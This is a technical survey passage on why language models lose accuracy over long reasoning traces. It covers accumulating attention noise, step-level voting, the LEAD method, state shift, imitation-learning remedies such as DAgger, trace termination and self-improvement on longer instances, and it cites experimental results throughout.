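### An error rate that grows with length

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation for such curves that doesn't assume reasoning collapses. They suppose that attention is always slightly inaccurate. When a text contains many similar tokens, such as digits, the small inaccuracies point in the same direction and add up. The model writes a wrong token once their total passes a threshold.

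Their formula gives accuracy from the length of the task, c, and two numbers fitted to each model and prompt. One, r, measures the noise, and the other, q, the number of directions in which errors can push the prediction. When q is 2, the formula becomes simple:

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r × c²))

The table compares it for r = 0.0001 with a constant step accuracy chosen to give the same result at length 100:

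| Length | Accumulating noise | Constant step accuracy (99.54%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |

When noise accumulates, accuracy stays high and then falls steeply, although nothing about the task or the model changes at that point. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi, with about 200,000 prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. The formula for independent errors fitted poorly. The accumulating-noise formula fitted most of the results well, but it failed completely on one task, and a version with uncorrelated inaccuracies fitted about as well overall. The results are therefore better evidence against a constant error rate than for this particular mechanism.

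If the error rate grows with length, extrapolating from p measured on short instances will overestimate the horizon. Unfamiliar states in harder instances could raise the error rate further.

### Asking the model to check itself

The easiest fix is to tell the model to check its own work. Sinha and colleagues asked models to verify the previous sum before each new addition and to recalculate the whole history if necessary. Gemma3 models improved at first, but the extra text soon filled the available space, and accuracy then fell more sharply. Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check. Recalculating the history is itself a long chain of additions, so errors can add up there too.

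### Voting on every step

Another approach is to run each step several times and take the majority. With three independent tries and a 1% error rate, the majority is wrong only if at least two tries are wrong:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

An error rate of 0.03% extends the horizon from 69 steps to about 2,300, with three times the work. Voting on complete answers would be much less useful. In a calculation of 1,000 steps, each try would be free of errors only 0.004% of the time, so two tries would almost never be correct and form a majority.

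Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used step voting on the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model covered one move. The prompt contained the solution strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new position. A program collected answers until one was three votes ahead of any other, then used the position from that answer for the next step.

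If the model is right with probability p and all wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case, the correct answer wins a vote with a required lead of d with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d)

When p = 99% and an answer needs a lead of three to win, about one vote in a million picks the wrong move. The chance of getting every move right is then 34%, and requiring a lead of four raises it to 99%. The lead needed for a given chance of success grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

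The program also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. In tests, short answers were wrong about 0.1% of the time, but those longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time. Discarding suspect answers helped mainly by reducing the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong, since repeated errors on the same step can win the vote.

The Hanoi run finished without an error, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model with no separate reasoning stage. One step needed 18 rounds of voting. But voting at each turn had only slightly improved results in Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task. One likely reason is that those models still read a long history, while each call in the Hanoi run started afresh.

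Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and the division into steps, and each step had one correct answer under that strategy. The error rate per step also stayed about the same as the number of disks grew. The run therefore shows that small, independent errors need not limit how many steps a model can complete, but not that a model can find the steps itself or that errors are as evenly distributed in other tasks.

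### Why extreme splitting prevents recovery

The distribution is less even in the puzzle Checkers Jumping. A row contains n red checkers, an empty cell and n blue checkers, and the two colours must swap places by sliding forward or jumping over a checker of the other colour. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the optimal strategy and made a separate call for each move, as in the million-step run.

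The models made almost no errors on most moves, but they were wrong more than half the time on a few hard ones. Voting makes errors on these moves more likely. If a model is right 40% of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise, requiring an answer to lead by three votes lowers the model's chance of success to 23%. One such step is enough to ruin the solution, even if overall accuracy is very high.

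The model usually chose the right move and then wrote the new row incorrectly. The o4-mini model tended to drop a checker from a long run of reds, and GPT-5.2 tended to add one to a long run of blues. Guo, Yang and colleagues found the same weakness when models copied repeated letters. In the Tower of Hanoi, every disk has its own number, which makes the position easier to copy.

Separate calls protect the model from its earlier mistakes but also remove the information that could reveal a mistake. After an error, the model receives only the faulty row in the next call and treats it as the current state. Pushkin and Abbé call this the *no-recovery bottleneck*.

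Their method, also called LEAD, keeps separate calls for easy moves and looks further ahead on hard ones:

1. The model predicts the next move several times, independently.
2. If all the predictions agree, the program accepts the move.
3. If they differ, the model predicts eight moves in a row, starting both from the current position and from the one before it.
4. The program discards any sequence that contradicts a move it has already accepted.
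5. The remaining sequences vote on the next move until one answer leads by three.

Starting earlier helps because a step that is hard at the beginning of a reply can be easy in the middle. On its hardest move with 15 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 was 50% accurate when it started at that move, 74% when it started one move earlier and 100% when it started two moves earlier. Correct earlier steps can thus help a model get later steps right, the opposite of the effect that Sinha and colleagues found for past mistakes.

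The table gives the share of puzzles solved over 50 runs:

| Model | Checkers per colour | Moves | Separate calls | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

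With voting, GPT-5.2 solved almost all the puzzles with 16 checkers per colour but none with 15. The number of moves evidently matters less here than whether the solution includes a position that the model consistently gets wrong.

With 13 checkers per colour, o4-mini used about 7 million tokens per solution under LEAD, compared with 1.5 million for voting alone. LEAD also fails if all of the model's first predictions make the same mistake, because the program then accepts the move without looking ahead. GPT-5.2 at 17 checkers needed 70 first predictions per move, instead of 17, to make such false agreement rare. Different models struggled with largely different moves, so combining their votes might also help, though Pushkin and Abbé did not test this.

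### Checking steps with a program

A program could catch many of these errors with less computation. In Checkers Jumping, it could detect a missing checker just by counting. The model could then try again before the faulty row reaches the next call.

Voting works only if the correct answer is more common than any wrong one. If a checker rejects every wrong step, the correct answer only has to appear sometimes. A step that the model gets right 40% of the time then needs 2.5 tries on average. Because no wrong step enters the trace, the error rate affects how many tries a solution takes but doesn't limit its length.

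Miranda proposes testing this with Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. When Lean rejects a step, the language model can go back and try another. The experiment would measure success at different proof lengths and compare it with the formula that treats errors as permanent and with a mathematical model that allows recovery. Miranda gives no results yet.

A checker's usefulness depends on what it can check. Lean can confirm that a step follows from the previous ones, but a valid step may not bring the proof closer to completion. Similarly, a legal move in the Tower of Hanoi can take the disks further from their goal. For a running sum, the only complete check is to do the addition again. Checking is most valuable when a correct step is hard to find but easy to verify, as in many proofs.

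## Unfamiliar intermediate states in harder instances

Condition 6 requires hard instances to contain only states on which the model learned the step function g. On other states, the model's step accuracy may be lower than it is on short instances.

### Comparing states in training and in hard instances

*State shift* is a difference between the states in hard instances and those in training. Because g takes both the question and the current state as input, the comparison has to cover question-state pairs. But the full question in a longer instance is always new, so a useful comparison includes only the part of the question that the step uses. Xiao and Liu (2023), in *Conditions for Length Generalization in Learning Reasoning Skills*, write such a step as f(y, x), where y is the latest result and x is the next piece of the question.

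Suppose a model learns to add lists of three two-digit numbers by keeping a running total, and the test lists have thirty. A sum of three never exceeds 297, and the model never has to add anything to a total above 198. A sum of thirty can reach 2,970. If the numbers are random, unfamiliar totals appear early:

| Number the model is adding | Chance that the total so far is above 198 |
|---|---|
| 3rd | 0% |
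| 4th | 23% |
| 5th | 64% |
| 6th | 90% |
| 10th | over 99.9% |

By the twentieth number, the total usually has four digits, and training included no additions to a four-digit number.

The same task modulo 10 doesn't have this problem. The state is one of ten digits and the next number is one of 90, which gives 900 pairs. Every pair can occur when the model adds the second number of a training list, so enough short lists cover every step of a long one.

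State shift also depends on step size. If the model adds column by column, each step involves only two digits and a carry, and most of these combinations occur in short lists, but some don't. In training, the hundreds column of the total is either empty or 1, so the model never adds a carry to a 5 there.

### States that grow

If a list can be any length, its running total has infinitely many possible values. No training set can cover them all, so Xiao and Liu's guarantee, which requires training on every possible input of a step, does not apply. In their experiment, a transformer learned to compute arctangents from points between 0.5 and 2 units from the origin. Accuracy fell steadily as they widened the test range to between 0.1 and 10 units.

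States can also grow as nesting deepens. Separate contexts limit how much of the nested state the model reads at once, and the recursive models that Yang and colleagues tested stayed accurate on much longer traces than ordinary models did.

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) studied multiplication, where the intermediate states grow with the size of the problem. They trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million questions with answers, which covered almost all products up to a size limit. Separately, they trained it on written traces of the steps. With traces, the model was nearly perfect on new problems within the size limit but failed completely beyond it. Training for 40 passes through the data, at a cost of $40,000, made no difference.

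To find out what the model had learned, Dziri and colleagues drew each calculation as a graph that links every result to the numbers used to compute it. For 7 × 49, the steps are 7 × 9 = 63, 7 × 4 = 28 and 28 + 6 = 34, which give 343. The *full computation* of the 34 includes everything that led to it. The researchers counted how often the full computation of each result in a test problem had appeared in training. Full computations from correctly solved problems had appeared much more often than those from failed ones. The researchers concluded that the model mostly matched memorized pieces of calculations instead of applying general rules.

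This is a correlation, and common computations may also be easier for other reasons, such as having smaller numbers. More direct evidence of memorization comes from products of four-digit and two-digit numbers, a size not included in training. For these problems, 82.3% of the correct final answers followed a trace with at least one error, so the model evidently did not get those answers from its written steps.

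Dziri and colleagues also found that most wrong results came from correct operations on wrong inputs, and took this as a sign that the model could do single steps but not combine them. Early mistakes could also explain this finding, since one early mistake makes every result that depends on it wrong, even if the model carries out all the later steps correctly.

GPT-3 dates from 2020, and multiplying larger numbers also made the questions and traces longer, so unfamiliar intermediate states were not the only possible cause of failure. Later training methods did much better on addition. *Beyond Single-Task* (Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on many other tasks and then on adding numbers of one to five digits. The model got 95% of 30-digit sums right, compared with 72% for DeepSeek-R1.

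### Steps that read only a small window

One way to avoid growing states is to write the problem so that each step depends on only a few short pieces of text, no matter how long the whole text is. Xiao and Liu developed this idea in three papers.

Their first measure, R, is the largest distance between two tokens that a single step has to combine. In the expression (3 + 2) × 1, the next operation combines the five tokens of (3 + 2). The first and last of these are four places apart, so R is 4. To decide whether a token belongs to the next operation, a model has to check the tokens within R places on either side, since the token might combine with any of them. It also has to check the next R places in each direction, in case those neighbors belong to another operation that comes first. A window of 4R + 1 tokens (17 in this case) is therefore enough. If R is finite, there are finitely many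 possible windows, and a learner trained on all of them can handle expressions of any length.

R depends on the format as well as the task. In 285 + 9805 written on one line, the two final digits are five places apart, and the distance grows with the length of the numbers. If the numbers are stacked, as on paper, the digits in each column form a single position and R is 1. Xiao and Liu trained transformers on sums of up to seven digits in both formats. The transformers failed beyond seven digits with the one-line format, but with the aligned format they were 100% accurate at every length tested, up to 20 digits.

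Some formats work even when R is infinite. Xiao and Liu (2025), in *Generalizing Reasoning Problems to Longer Lengths*, call a format *(n, r)-consistent* if at most n windows of r tokens each are enough to determine every token of the next state. The windows can be any distance apart, but the same windows must always lead to the same token. Ordinary addition fails this test. In the next two examples, $ stands for a carry of 1 and the model has already written the last digit, 0:

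| Current state | Windows | Correct next digit |
|---|---|---|
| 123 + 567 = $0 | 123, 567 and $0 | 2 + 6 + 1 = 9 |
| 12342 + 45678 = $0 | the same three also occur here | 4 + 7 + 1 = 12, so write 2 |

A learner that has seen only the first example could reasonably write 9 in the second. Marking the digits to add next and the place for the result removes the conflict, because the three windows around the marks then always determine the next digit. The marks serve the same purpose as the pointers in Abbe and colleagues' parity format, but here a proof connects them to the number of different inputs that a step can have.

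In 2023, Xiao and Liu had found no multiplication format that worked on longer numbers. By 2025 they had an 11-line format that did, with marks for the current digits, the ends of the numbers and the place for the result. A transformer trained on numbers of up to five digits multiplied numbers of up to ten digits with 100% accuracy. Division was almost as accurate, with three test results below 100%. Tests on even longer numbers revealed further errors, although the formats still met the condition.

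Such errors don't contradict the theorem, which proves that a transformer with suitable weights exists but not that training finds it. The training data also can't cover every window. 13 symbols can form nearly 10¹⁹ strings of 17 tokens, but the arithmetic models trained on 12.8 million steps. Many of those strings are not valid arithmetic, but the models' perfect scores on expressions of up to 99 tokens probably required some generalization to new windows, which the theory does not explain.

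The formats also depend on people who already know the procedure. Xiao and Liu describe an automatic way to construct a format, but it takes too much computation to be practical. They leave open whether every reasoning problem has a suitable format.

### New combinations of familiar parts

A state can be unfamiliar even if it is no larger than those in training. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch to apply two operations to strings of letters. One operation replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem required two operations in a row, and the model wrote the intermediate string.

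In one experiment, training included every ordered pair of the two operations except moving a letter twice, so the models had practised each operation as both the first and second step. On the missing combination, they wrote the correct intermediate string every time, but only 0.01% of their final answers were right, compared with 100% on combinations from training.

Because the combination was missing from the training data, two rules fit that data. A model could carry out the operation named in the question, or it could always replace the letters after moving one. Zhao and colleagues report that the models tended to follow the most similar sequence from training. The models quickly learned the missing combination from further training in which it made up only about 0.015% of the data. This suggests that they had the capacity to do the step and lacked only a few examples.

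Zhao and colleagues relate such failures to *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of cases. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. If error is measured from 0 to 1, their theorem limits the test error to the sum of the training error, twice this distance, and a term that shrinks with more examples. When every test question is longer than every training question, the distance is 1, so the limit is at least 2, which is uninformative because the error can't exceed 1. Comparing single steps can be more informative. In the thirty-number sum, totals above 198 never occur in training but have a 90% chance of occurring at the sixth number, so the distance there is at least 0.9. For the sum modulo 10, the distance can be close to 0.

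### Missing and wrong steps in the training data

*Data Shifts Hurt CoT* (Yin, Banerjee and Singh, 2025) proves what happens when the training data for a trace is unbalanced or contains errors. It uses Kim and Suzuki's method for parity with k hidden relevant bits, which the trace combines in pairs. Each bit is 1 or −1, so the parity is the product of the relevant bits. The network's feed-forward layer already computes the product of two values, so training only has to find which two tokens to multiply at each step.

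They change the training data in two ways:

- With probability ρ, all the bits of an example are random. Otherwise the relevant bits are all 1 or all −1, and only the others are random.
- Some of the intermediate results have the wrong sign.

The test always uses random bits. The theorem shows that, as the number of bits grows, a single training update is enough for success exactly when it favours the two correct tokens over all others by a large enough margin at every step of the trace.

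When all examples are random, training fails if the result of any one step doesn't match the product of its two input values in half or more of the examples. One wrong sign, in the result or in either input, causes a mismatch, but two wrong signs cancel out. With 64 relevant bits there are 63 steps, so flipping half of the results for one step changes less than 0.8% of all intermediate results, yet it ruins the final answer.

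Unbalanced examples make training harder even if every result is correct, and training always fails if ρ is 0. This is because when all relevant bits are equal, the first steps only multiply 1 by 1 or −1 by −1, so every intermediate result is 1. Training then never includes a step that multiplies 1 by −1, and the intermediate results contain no clue about which of them belong together.

Yin and colleagues also prove that a one-layer transformer can learn to answer directly from a mixture of random and unbalanced examples, because the relevant bits agree unusually often and so stand out. They call it surprising that the trace does worse here. But the direct network has a different built-in function that computes the parity of all k bits at once, so the comparison provides little evidence about models that must also learn this function.

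In experiments with 128 bits, 64 of them relevant, they trained one-layer transformers for 5,000 passes on 35 combinations of data imbalance and wrong-label rate. Balanced data gave the lowest error, except when 40% of the labels for the first two steps were wrong. The theorem predicts that training tolerates 40% wrong labels, but only for an extremely large number of bits. The imbalance and wrong labels are in the training examples and don't come from testing on longer instances, so the study is relevant to condition 6 mainly because it shows how much missing combinations can increase error.

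### States that follow the model's own mistakes

Training traces usually contain only correct states. When a model makes a mistake, its next step may start from a state that no correct trace contains, such as a list with a missing element. Sinha and colleagues planted errors and found that past mistakes can make new ones more likely.

Researchers who train robots and game-playing programs to copy an expert studied this problem long before language models wrote traces. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the total error can grow with the square of the number of steps. Let ε(i) be the model's error rate at step i on states from correct traces, and let ε be the average of these rates over k steps. The argument then goes as follows:

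1. Up to its first mistake, the model follows a correct trace, so the chance that the first mistake comes at step i is at most ε(i).
2. After that, the states may be unlike any in training. In the worst case, the model gets all remaining steps wrong, which makes at most k mistakes in total.
3. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most k × (ε(1) + … + ε(k)). The rates add up to kε, so the limit is k²ε.

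With an error rate of 0.1% per step and 100 steps, the limit is 10 mistakes. If the model were as accurate after a mistake as before it, the expected number would be 0.1.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that errors can grow this fast. They cite an example whose formula also describes running parity, where one faulty step makes all later parities wrong until another faulty step flips them back. With the same figures, a model would make 0.1 faulty steps on average but write 4.7 wrong parities. Both parities occur in training, so no state is unfamiliar. Quadratic growth in wrong results therefore does not prove state shift.

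For a calculation with one right answer, one uncorrected mistake spoils the result, and further mistakes make it no worse. The bound matters more when performance at every step matters, as in steering a car, or when the model can still recover.

### Training on self-generated states

The remedy is to train the model on the states it reaches by itself. Ross and Bagnell's first method trains a separate rule for each step, using the states that the earlier rules produce. This is impractical for long tasks, and it gives up the single shared step on which generalization to longer instances depends. Ross and colleagues therefore proposed DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which trains one rule for all steps:

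1. Train the model on the expert's traces.
2. Let the model run by itself and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the correct next step from each of these states.
4. Add the answers to the training data, train again and repeat.

After enough rounds, the expected extra cost is at most about u × k × ε, plus a constant, where ε is the error rate on the model's own states and u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. If the expert can repair any mistake within a few steps, u stays small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to k. If a mistake is permanent, u can be as large as k, and the growth is quadratic again. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game and Super Mario Bros., where it did better than earlier methods.

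*Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) likewise credits training on the learner's own runs for the ability to recover from mistakes. For written traces, however, the benefit depends on what the expert gives as the correct next step. Suppose the running total should be 245 but the model wrote 254, and the next number is 30. If the expert answers 284, the model learns to add correctly from a wrong total, but the final answer is still wrong. To repair the error, the expert would have to go back to the question, and the trace format would have to allow corrections. Under the inductive scratchpad's strict rule, g(Q, 254) is 284, so the error remains.

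The same procedure can reduce the other kinds of state shift. If the model runs on lists of thirty numbers, it reaches totals above 198, and a program can supply the correct next total for each. This requires labels for single steps of hard instances but not for their final answers, so it suits tasks where steps are easy to check. Self-training, studied by Huang, Wen and colleagues in *Transformers Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, needs no expert but works only while the model is accurate at the new length.

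### Measuring state shift

Accuracy on whole problems can't show how much state shift matters, because longer instances also bring longer texts, harder lookups and more chances for error. A better test gives the model a state in a fresh context, asks for one step and compares the result with the correct one. For the running total, three groups of states would be useful:

| State given to the model | Example | Possible cause of lower accuracy |
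|---|---|---|
| Correct and included in training | a total of 150 | none, this is the baseline |
| Correct, of familiar size, but left out of training | a total of 127, if training omitted all totals from 120 to 139 | unfamiliarity alone |
| Correct but larger than any in training | a total of 1,127 | unfamiliarity and size together |

The numbers to add should be the same in all three groups. Another test could use wrong states from the model's own runs and count a step as correct if it follows from the given state. A wrong running total such as 154 may be just as familiar to the model as the right one, so malformed states should be counted separately.

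Small differences in step accuracy would matter over a long sum. If accuracy is 99.9% on familiar totals and 99% on unfamiliar ones, and 26 of the 30 steps involve unfamiliar totals, the chance of a flawless run is about 77%, compared with 97% if every total were familiar.

Dziri and colleagues came close to this measurement by checking which computations had appeared in training, but they grouped the computations by whether the final answer was right rather than whether each step was. Outsiders can't search the training data of most large language models. But researchers can train a small model from scratch, as Zhao and colleagues did, or teach a large one an invented operation and choose which cases to leave out.

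## Traces longer than any seen in training

A model can carry out the step correctly on every state and still get a long instance wrong by repeating the step too few or too many times. Condition 7 requires the trace to continue for as long as the instance needs and then end.

### How a trace ends

A model predicts the end token like any other token. Suppose it learns running parity from strings of 1 to 20 bits. Every training trace that reaches a 20th parity ends there. The rule "stop when no bits are left" fits this data, but so does "stop when no bits are left, or after 20 parities". On a string of 40 bits, the second rule ends the trace halfway, even if every parity up to that point is correct.

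The depth-first-search model that failed at 12 steps had apparently learned a fixed number of steps in this way, though position numbers not seen in training may also have contributed. The opposite failure occurs when a model misses the point where it should answer and keeps writing until it runs out of space.

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes *budget forcing*, in which a program controls how long a model reasons. The program can extend a trace by blocking the token that ends the reasoning and adding the word "Wait", or cut it short by inserting that token. The model s1-32B did better on reasoning benchmarks when budget forcing gave it more computation. But the program has no information about how many steps an instance needs, and a parity model that stopped after bit 20 would still have to find bit 21 when made to continue.

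A model can repeat a step the right number of times and still fail if the step gets worse with repetition. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, studied small transformers that repeat their layers instead of writing out steps. In one design, the length of the input sets the number of repeats, so the network can't stop early. After training on inputs of up to 12 tokens, its intermediate results were still perfect on inputs of 15 tokens. On inputs of 20 tokens, it was right about 94% of the time at the 14th step and became unreliable at later steps as its internal state degraded.

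### Traces rebuilt to the trained length

Zhao and colleagues also used their letter puzzles to test other string lengths. Models trained only on four-letter strings solved every four-letter problem but none with two, three, five or six letters.

In one test, a model had to replace each letter of IGLLQ with the letter 13 places later, then move the first letter to the end. The correct trace is VTYYD, followed by the answer TYYDV. The model wrote TYY and answered TYYV, which has four letters, like every answer in its training data.

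Another model had learned to apply the letter replacement twice and then received a problem that required it only once, turning AABD into NNOQ. The model wrote the trace NOAZNNOQ, which ends with the correct result, but answered AABD. A second replacement would produce that answer, since moving a letter 13 places twice leads back to the original letter.

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in two pretrained models after further training on two-step problems:

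| Model | One step | Two steps (as in training) | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 0% | 100% | 0.26% |

Larger models can evidently learn a fixed trace length too. But always writing two steps fitted this training data perfectly, so the result is weak evidence about models trained on traces of many lengths. Zhou and colleagues' counting models also needed training on many lengths. Similarly, in Zhao and colleagues' own experiments, padding every training text to the same size did not help with other lengths, but varying the effective lengths, by packing texts together and cutting them at a maximum length, did.

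Large reasoning models can write much longer calculations, as GPT-5 did when it added more than 2,000 numbers in one reply. Outsiders can't tell whether these calculations are longer than any the models saw in training. Zhao and colleagues list their lack of access to training data as a limitation of their study.

### Proofs longer than the training median

*Boule or Baguette?* (Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan, 2026) tested longer traces on a much larger scale. Its dataset, PITA, contains more than 23 million statements in propositional logic, which connects simple statements with words such as "and", "or" and "implies". The model must classify each statement as true or false.

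Each statement comes with a Lean proof, which serves as the trace. A search procedure produced these proofs, and they include its dead ends, each followed by a return to an earlier state. A statement counts as false if the search runs out of branches, so the model has to recognize when none are left.

Tong and colleagues trained some models to write the proof before the answer and others to answer directly. For each of four sets of statements, they trained on statements with proofs up to the median length, then tested on statements with longer proofs. Both kinds of model did well on new statements whose proofs were within the training lengths.

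The sets differ in *depth*, the number of different proof states a trace goes through, and in *breadth*, the number of different statements of a given size. The table shows average accuracy on longer proofs for Qwen2.5-Coder models, with 7 billion parameters for the pigeonhole set and 32 billion for the others:

| Set | Shape | Direct prediction | With a trace | Traces that gave no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
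| All connectives | broad and shallow | 78.6% | 88.3% | 2.3% |
| Only "implies" | broad and shallow | 34.8% | 76.4% | 1.9% |
| Lists joined by "or" | narrow and deeper | 100% | 96.6% | 3.0% |
| Pigeonhole | narrow and deepest | 83.4% | 36.6% | 49.4% |

Traces helped on the broad sets. Part of the large gain on "implies" comes from a drop in the share of true statements, from 99% in training to 14% in the test. The direct model correctly classified most of the true statements but only 27% of the false ones, while the trace model correctly classified 80% of the false ones when it gave an answer.

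The pigeonhole statements specify which holes each pigeon may occupy, and the task is to decide whether two pigeons must share a hole. Their proofs can be exponentially long. On these statements, the trace model was 47 points behind on average, and Tong and colleagues report a largest gap of about 50 points.

About half of the pigeonhole traces reached the 32,000-token limit without an answer and were counted as errors. Of the traces that gave an answer, about 72% were right. If the unfinished traces had been equally accurate, the trace model would still have trailed, 72% to 83%. Failure to terminate therefore accounts for most of the gap, but probably not all.

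Tong and colleagues also used Lean to check 100 pigeonhole traces from one model. On average, the first 82% of the steps in a trace were valid, but only 37 traces were valid throughout. None of the 15 traces that ended with "true" was a valid proof.

The narrow sets may also suit direct prediction for reasons unrelated to trace length. In the "or" set, the model only has to check whether one variable appears in a list, which attention can do in a single pass. The 51,000 statements in the pigeonhole set come from only 36 conditions, with brackets in different places. The brackets do not affect whether a statement is true, so a direct model could do well by recognizing the condition. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison does not separate depth and breadth from other differences, such as vocabulary and the number of tokens.

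A simpler experiment compared two rules for when the trace should stop. A one-layer transformer had to determine whether one symbol leads to another along one of several chains, and the test pairs were further apart than the training pairs. The model generalized much better when its trace always listed the whole chain than when the trace stopped as soon as it reached the second symbol. Whole-chain traces are the same length for every pair, so the model never has to write a longer trace than it did in training.

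All the PITA models learned from ready-made proofs. A model that learns from its own traces through reinforcement learning might find shorter ones or learn to stop more reliably, but the study did not test this.

### Training on the model's own longer answers

Models can often solve instances slightly longer than those in training. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, used this to extend the range in rounds:

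1. Train the model on correctly labelled instances up to some length.
2. Have it answer new instances that are slightly longer, for example by one digit.
3. Discard answers that are likely to be wrong.
4. Add the remaining answers to the training data, train again and repeat.

Their small transformers had 14 million parameters and no position encodings:

| Task | Longest correctly labelled instances | Length reached | Filter |
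|---|---|---|---|
| Addition with reversed digits | 16 digits | 100 digits | none |
| Copying a string of digits | 10 digits | 120 digits | none |
| Addition in the usual order | 10 digits | about 70 digits | length |
| Multiplication with written steps | 5 by 5 digits | 10 by 10 digits | length and voting |
| Shortest path through a maze | 9 moves | 30 moves | voting |

In the last three tasks, the method failed without a filter. After seven rounds of multiplication without one, 13.7% of the products of two six-digit numbers were right. Most wrong answers were too short, and their traces often lacked one or more steps. The *length filter* therefore discards short outputs, which for multiplication meant any output more than 10 tokens shorter than the longest one in the same batch. Applying it doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

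For *voting*, Lee and colleagues trained five multiplication models from different random starts and kept an answer only if at least four agreed. On products of five-digit and six-digit numbers, the individual models were right 31% of the time on average, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were correct. For mazes, voting among three models worked about as well as a program that checked the path. Checking every move helped more than checking only whether the path ended in the right place.

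If too many wrong answers pass the filter, each round makes the next one worse. For example, errors in the 20-digit labels make the model less accurate on 21 digits, and its 21-digit answers become the next labels. Lee and colleagues call this an *error avalanche*. To test how much error the method tolerates, they deliberately added wrong labels to reversed addition. Labels with missing or slightly altered digits did more harm than random numbers, perhaps because a model can learn a regular mistake more easily than a random one. The model tolerated more wrong labels after 20 rounds than after five.

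The models also memorized their mistakes. When a model labelled 19-digit problems wrongly, its accuracy on those problems fell further in later rounds. This did not always stop progress, since a model could memorize a few wrong examples as exceptions and still generalize to longer numbers.

The method needs a reliable measure of difficulty, so that the instances in each round are only slightly harder than those in the last. With a faster schedule, the model reached 10-by-10 multiplication in 19 rounds instead of 41, but the next sizes were chosen by accuracy on a test set, which requires correct answers for longer instances. The model must also generalize a little before the first round, and Lee and colleagues note that models trained to multiply without written steps do not.

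### Joining short answers into longer labels

A program can also label a long instance by joining the model's answers to short ones. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, did this for addition. To label 1133 + 2244, the model solves 11 + 22 and 33 + 44, and the program joins 33 and 77 into 3377. The model then learns to produce the whole sum directly.

Joining the sums of separate blocks gives a wrong label when a carry crosses from one block to the next. For 1160 + 2245, the blocks give 33 and 105, so the joined label is 33105 instead of 3405. Shin and colleagues discarded such cases. A model that started with numbers of 3 to 7 digits then reached 23 digits. It also solved sums with carries between blocks, perhaps because it had learned carries within blocks.

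A model's accuracy on short problems strongly affects how well it later does on longer ones. On a task of finding routes through a grid, models started with single rooms and trained on up to 13. A model with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms ended with an average of 80.9% on the larger grids, while one that started at 79.9% ended at 19.4%.

Joined labels can also omit a kind of answer. In one task, the model had to find the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string. Joining 01111 and 11200 creates a run of six 1s, but the program takes the longer of the two separate runs and labels the joined string as four. Discarding these strings removes the wrong labels but also most examples of long runs. When a run across the join was three symbols longer than any run in the two parts, accuracy was close to zero, and more rounds of training would not supply the missing examples.

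The method also worked on chains of text-processing commands. A 2-billion-parameter model was trained on chains of up to four commands and improved on chains of five and six. Its accuracy on chains of two to six commands averaged 88% when every command in them had also appeared in the training chains. When the model had practised every command only on its own, accuracy was 46%, so the longer chains also had to satisfy condition 6.

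### Borrowing length from a related task

Sometimes long, correctly labelled examples are available for a related task. Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, trained transformers on short instances of a main task together with longer instances of an auxiliary one:

| Main task | Training length | Auxiliary task | Training length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition with reversed digits | 16 digits | Adding without carries, and marking where carries occur | 32 digits |
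| Addition with reversed digits | 8 digits | Multiplying by 3 with written steps | 16 digits |
| Copying a string | 16 characters | Finding the character that followed a given piece of text | 32 characters |
| Depth-first-search trace | 32 maze cells | Shortest path | 64 maze cells |

Models trained on the main task alone failed on inputs longer than those in training. With the auxiliary task, the best runs often generalized to about the same length on both tasks. Long inputs alone were not enough, since the model did not learn to add longer numbers when the auxiliary task was only to copy the first number.

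The result was unstable, however. With the same data, the model generalized from some random starts but not others, and accuracy at the longer lengths fluctuated during training. In one group of addition tasks, transfer worked best when neither task's training length was more than twice the other's. Cai and colleagues also found that transfer was stronger when the two tasks used the same attention heads, which suggests that the model was reusing part of the procedure.

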